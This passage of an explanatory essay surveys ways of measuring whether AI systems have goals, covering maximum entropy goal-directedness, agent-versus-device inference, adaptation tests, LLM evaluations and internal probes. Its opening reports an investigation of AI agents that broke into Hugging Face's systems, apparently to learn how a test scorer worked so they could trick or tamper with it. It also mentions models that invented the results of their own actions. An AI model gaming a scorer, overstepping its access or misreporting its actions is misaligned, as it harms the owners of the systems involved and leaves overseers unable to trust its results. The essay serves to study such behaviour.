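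METR then investigated the July incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The Redwood researcher's summary, which has the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), says that the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task.

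Both accounts fit the break-in, but they make different predictions. If the agents' goal was to get the answers, better protection for the answers would have removed their reason to attack. If their goal was to understand the scorer, they would still have had reason to break into any system that might hold information about it. METR also found that many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

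As with the frog, the agents' goal has other descriptions along the same chain. The agents wanted to understand the scorer in order to trick it, and to trick it in order to pass the test, so "they wanted to pass" is also true. That description is less useful to someone deciding what to protect, because it fits both accounts.

METR's judgement rests mainly on the agents' written reasoning, which is internal evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't have. But an agent's stated reason may leave out part of what caused its action, and there was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. Before this investigation, METR had urged companies to find out what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produce them. The August report covers the agents' reasoning in July but not their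 training, so we don't know which rewards, if any, had made them so interested in scorers.

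## The mouse in the maze: measuring whether an AI system has a goal

METR studied the goals of OpenAI's agents only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Safety researchers would like to detect goals earlier, including goals that nobody specified. For example, engineers might suspect that a recommender system is steering its users' tastes, but not know in which direction. Nobody wrote this aim into the system, so the engineers can't find it in the design documents. They need a test they can apply to the system itself.

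In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use the example of a mouse in a maze and propose a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, that quantifies Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. They define a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal.

### The mouse and the cheese

A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

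A causal model of this scene has three variables: the cheese's position *S*, the mouse's move *D*, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, *T*. An arrow runs from *S* to *D* because the cheese's position affects the move, and arrows run from both to *T*. The model specifies how likely each value of a variable is, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. Because the arrows stand for causes, the model also predicts what would happen if somebody interfered, for instance by pushing the mouse to the left.

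A researcher turns this model into a causal influence diagram by labeling *D* as a decision and adding a utility that depends on *T*, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The label and the utility are both hypotheses about the mouse.

The next step is to work out how a mouse with this utility would behave. A perfect mouse would always reach the cheese, but a clumsy mouse may want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. Here, these policies all have the form

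P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

The number β sets the precision. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. The researcher picks the β that best predicts the real mouse. The score is the average number of bits by which this prediction beats uniform guessing:

average of [log₂ P(the mouse's move) − log₂ ½].

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is 0.69, which predicts exactly that rate. The score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits.

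| What the mouse does | Best β | Score for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | Infinite | 1 bit |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.28 bits |
| Goes towards it half the time, at random | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always goes away from the cheese | Minus infinity | 1 bit |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it goes. It would score 1 bit for the goal of being on the left. The mouse in the last row scores as high as the one in the first because always missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative. The sign would then distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid it only if neither reliably does the opposite of what it wants,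 like the perverse planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

If the goal is unknown, the researcher can try every utility function over some chosen variables and keep the highest score. For *T* alone there are effectively only three: a preference for cheese, a preference for no cheese, and indifference.

### Means, ends and a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if we multiply the utility by a nonzero number or add a constant to it. They also prove that the score is never negative, that it can't exceed 10 bits for a series of ten two-way choices, and that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one, which is why long tasks can score higher than short ones.

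Another theorem says that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. A system with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so someone watching for long-term plans can look for signs of them without waiting a week. But the theorem also means that the score can never be higher for an end than for the means that leads to it, which confirms the regress that troubled Daniel Filan's readers. If a liver affects its owner's income only through health, and health only through the chemistry of the blood, it scores at least as high for chemistry as for health, and at least as high for health as for income.

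The researchers ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. A wind sometimes blows it an extra square up. As the researchers made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero.

They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time. The table's scores use natural logarithms, as in the paper, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.

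| Size of the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming than hitting a small one, so the scores in the middle column mostly fall. The scores in the right-hand column hardly change, because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares however many others there are, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the true reward does. (In the first row, the right-hand score should in principle be at least as high as the middle one, but the search doesn't always find the best function.) As in CoinRun, the reward used to train the agent was not the best predictor of the agent's behaviour. With four squares, the agent scored almost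 twice as high for a narrower goal as for the one the researchers had optimised it for.

All these scores depend on which variables the researcher includes. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for its own actions, because there is always a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model for the text it outputs. If the researcher leaves out the variable that the system is steering, the score may be misleadingly low. The measure also covers only the situations that the system gets into, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first moves lead them to different parts of a maze.

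### Agent or device?

Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm each minute, and a thermostat always switches the heater on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. By this measure, the thermostat scores 1 bit a minute for keeping the room near 20 degrees. But if we call the direction of heat flow a "decision", a thin wall shared with a neighbour's flat at 20 degrees also scores 1 bit a minute. Any variable can count as a decision under this measure, so someone who wants to exclude the wall has to do so before calculating the score.

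Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier compared two kinds of explanation directly. A device explanation is a rule that connects inputs to outputs. An agent explanation names an objective and derives the behaviour from it. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *B*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and *B* is the same for the device explanations. Simpler explanations can count for more in the averages.

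On this account, a falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't predict that a thrown stone will follow a parabola, while Newton's laws do. The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because it is about equally simple to describe as a device ("if the room is colder than the setting, heat it") or as an agent ("keep the room close to the setting").

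One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. A device would choose each move based on its previous move and whatever was in the square ahead, which allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent would head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the odds were almost 100,000 to one in favour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

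Two other paths show how much the result depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one, the triangle followed the walls, and the method classified it as a device. The only goals on the list were balloons, so avoiding walls couldn't count as a goal, though somebody might see it as one. In the other, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. An agent explained this path far better than a device did if agents could switch goals, but a device explained it better if they couldn't. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective.

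### If the heater had cooled the room

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues' method might classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The method considers only what a system does, and the rock does the best possible thing for stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose asking what the system would do if its actions had different effects. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set different ones if its customers were more sensitive to price.

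Their version of the mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. When the mouse tries to move, it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. Trying to go right therefore gets it the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and trying to go left with probability 0.3. Now suppose we make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese will start trying to go left, once it has had enough attempts to learn about the ice. A mouse that merely has a habit of going right will carry on as before. For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy in this way.

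We can apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, so by this test it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The same reasoning applies to most AI systems trained by reward. After training, the policy is fixed and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so the training process passes the test but the policy alone does not. Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is close to saying that a thermostat's purpose is derived. It also resembles selected-effect accounts, in which a heart's function comes from the process that shaped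 it. A frog, for example, would presumably keep snapping at flies that had lost their nutrients, but selection would change what frogs snap at over many generations.

Modern language models are harder to classify. If we tell one that two buttons have swapped functions, it may well press the other button without retraining. That would make it an agent in its own right, at least for changes that someone can explain to it.

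MacDermott and colleagues credit the adaptation test as their inspiration but have two main objections to it. It gives a yes-or-no answer, while they think goal-directedness comes in degrees. It also requires the researcher to label some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms", and the theory doesn't determine which ones. We can draw the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that the test has an advantage over their own measure, because a researcher who changes the circumstances may be able to distinguish a real goal from one that merely coincided with it in the situations observed so far. They suggest combining the two methods by recalculating the score after each change, but leave this for future work.

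### The maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It tests MacDermott and colleagues' measure with variations on the mouse example.

In one variation, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. In another variation, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same.

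The theorem about outcomes that a system can't affect covers both cases, since it gives both the mouse and the stone a score of zero for the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it may deal with the stone. For the empty maze, they reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but equally goal-directed here means not goal-directed at all, and a measure can correctly give every behaviour zero, just as a thermometer correctly reads zero for every block of ice at its melting point. A more serious problem is that a hungry mouse searching every corner of the empty maze would also score zero for cheese, even though it is looking for cheese. Definitions based on feedback had the same problem with the torpedo in the empty bay.

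Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the theorem may or may not apply, depending on how we set up the model. If the model records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy has the same result. The most random policy that achieves this result is then uniform guessing, so the score is zero. The mouse could still score above zero if the model also recorded which way it went or how long it took, but that score would be for a different goal.

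The theorem doesn't help when there are two mice. Each can smell the cheese, and each sees what the other decides as they move at the same time. Each mouse's move therefore depends on the other's, but the causal diagrams behind the measure don't allow circular dependence. If the second mouse sees the first walking away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for breaking such problems into smaller ones, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher could avoid the circularity by fixing one mouse's policy and treating that mouse as part of the maze. The other mouse would then get a score, but that score might change as soon as its rival learned something. This matters for AI because many real systems, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face, work alongside others.

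Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it being hungry, and it may or may not still go for the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat it. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and then we have to say which of the two goals the system has. The same problem came up with the frog. The CliffWorld results show that the measure doesn't avoid it, since an agent built for the large goal scored higher for a smaller one. More experiments, such as offering the mouse a different cheese, could rule out some of the descriptions that fit every experiment so far, but not all of them.

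Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a particular formal model fits a system, not a property of the system on its own. They don't think this makes such scores useless, but for safety they would rather put AI agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watch for harmful behaviour, which doesn't require deciding what any agent's goal is.

### A matter of frames

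The thermostat failed the adaptation test alone and passed it together with its designers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes from cases like this, arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of four commitments that an observer has to make first. One is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. For a person with a stick, we could reasonably include the stick or leave it out. Another is what counts as the source of an action. The paper considers these choices arbitrary and extends the point to causal models, where the frame includes the choice of variables.

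In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies in defence of measurement. A score like MacDermott and colleagues' does depend on an interpretation, but the interpretation is an explicit candidate objective, so anyone can check how well it accounts for the behaviour. Clark concedes that a high score shows only that the system behaves as if it were maximising some objective, not that the objective is the system's own.

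This reply is partly right. Speed also depends on a frame, and we don't consider it a mere matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the objective, the variables and the boundary will calculate the same score for the mouse, which is one thing we wanted from a physical definition. However, physicists have formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, so observers in different frames can see that they are describing the same motion. There is no such formula for goals, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves a precise mathematical account of the frames to later research.

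### Able but unwilling

A language model that does a task badly may lack the ability or may not be trying. MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't separate the two, because incompetence and indifference both make behaviour look more random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by testing a model's abilities first. Their measure is

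(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model that makes full use of its abilities, however limited, scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. Suppose there are four blocks, and that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, while the tallest two make one of 17 cm. When a model's only job is to measure blocks, it does so well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but the towers it actually builds average only 15.9 cm. It has gained 0.9 cm over random choice when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so it scores 0.5. A second model measures so badly that it could reach only 16 cm, but it scores 1 because it does reach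 16 cm.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often measured the blocks too few times to find out which were tallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling the models to try harder helped only a little.

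The tests took place in March and April 2025, so they cover none of today's models. They also left out "thinking" models, which tended to invent the results of their own actions. The measure also depends on identifying the right abilities. A model that measures carefully when that is the whole task, but carelessly when it is part of a larger job, may be unwilling to take care, or may be bad at combining skills, an ability the separate tests don't cover.

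Another experiment measured persistence, one of Ernest Nagel's marks of goal-directed behaviour. The model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the researchers recorded whether the model gave up or started again. As a second sign of persistence, they counted the measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a block's height. They warn, though, that a language model can also repeat an action because it is stuck in a loop, which is more like habit than determination.

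### Looking for goals inside the model

In Everitt and colleagues' tests, the instructions give the model its goal. To find a goal that nobody stated, researchers may have to look at a model's internal states. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from those states.

One measure of whether an AI system has a goal starts from the idea that an agent has to plan ahead if it gets a reward in only a few situations. A policy's score is how likely it would be to arise from such sparse rewards, divided by how likely it would be to arise from rewards spread over all situations. If both kinds of reward are equally common and a classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from sparse rewards, the policy scores 0.8/0.2, or 4.

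For language models, Xu and Rivera used a rough equivalent. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token of the answer and others on one random token. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies corrected on ten tokens between the other two kinds. They report an accuracy above 70% and call the results preliminary. The classifier detects something about how a model was trained, but it is unclear whether it detects goals, because nobody has shown that a model corrected on one token per answer plans further ahead than one corrected on all of them.

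Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such probes can work, because different systems, or even one system, may pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then tried to train a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. They concede that they may have used the wrong kind of classifier. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from pursuing a goal, and they used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used the activity that the weights produce.

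### A map inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches in a maze. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, takes the place of the mouse. At each step it reads a text version of the whole maze, including its own position and the goal, and chooses a move. In one set of tests, 97% of its moves were optimal in mazes 7 squares wide, and 79% in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

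The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, square by square. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its reconstruction of the walls was vague, but even in the largest mazes, its best predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares off. A simple linear probe did much worse, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a straightforward form.

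Arghal and colleagues used this map to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it "believed". On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. If the map is the model's picture of the maze, many of the model's failures come from a wrong picture and not from failing to pursue the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees only behaviour, doesn't have this kind of internal evidence. But some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the model must have been using information that the reconstruction missed.

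It is also uncertain whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the activity in single layers at the points where they had read the map, the model's behaviour didn't change. It changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and then only at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its answer. A signal can be readable without the system using it, as with the transistors that flickered along with the brightness of the screen.

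In this study, too, the instructions stated the goal, but some of the mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time in these mazes, compared with 76% in the same mazes without a key.

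Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. Getting the key may therefore be a small example of a goal that nobody specified, or the key may be only a distraction. To find out, they could move the useless key further from the route and measure how many extra steps the model takes to get it.
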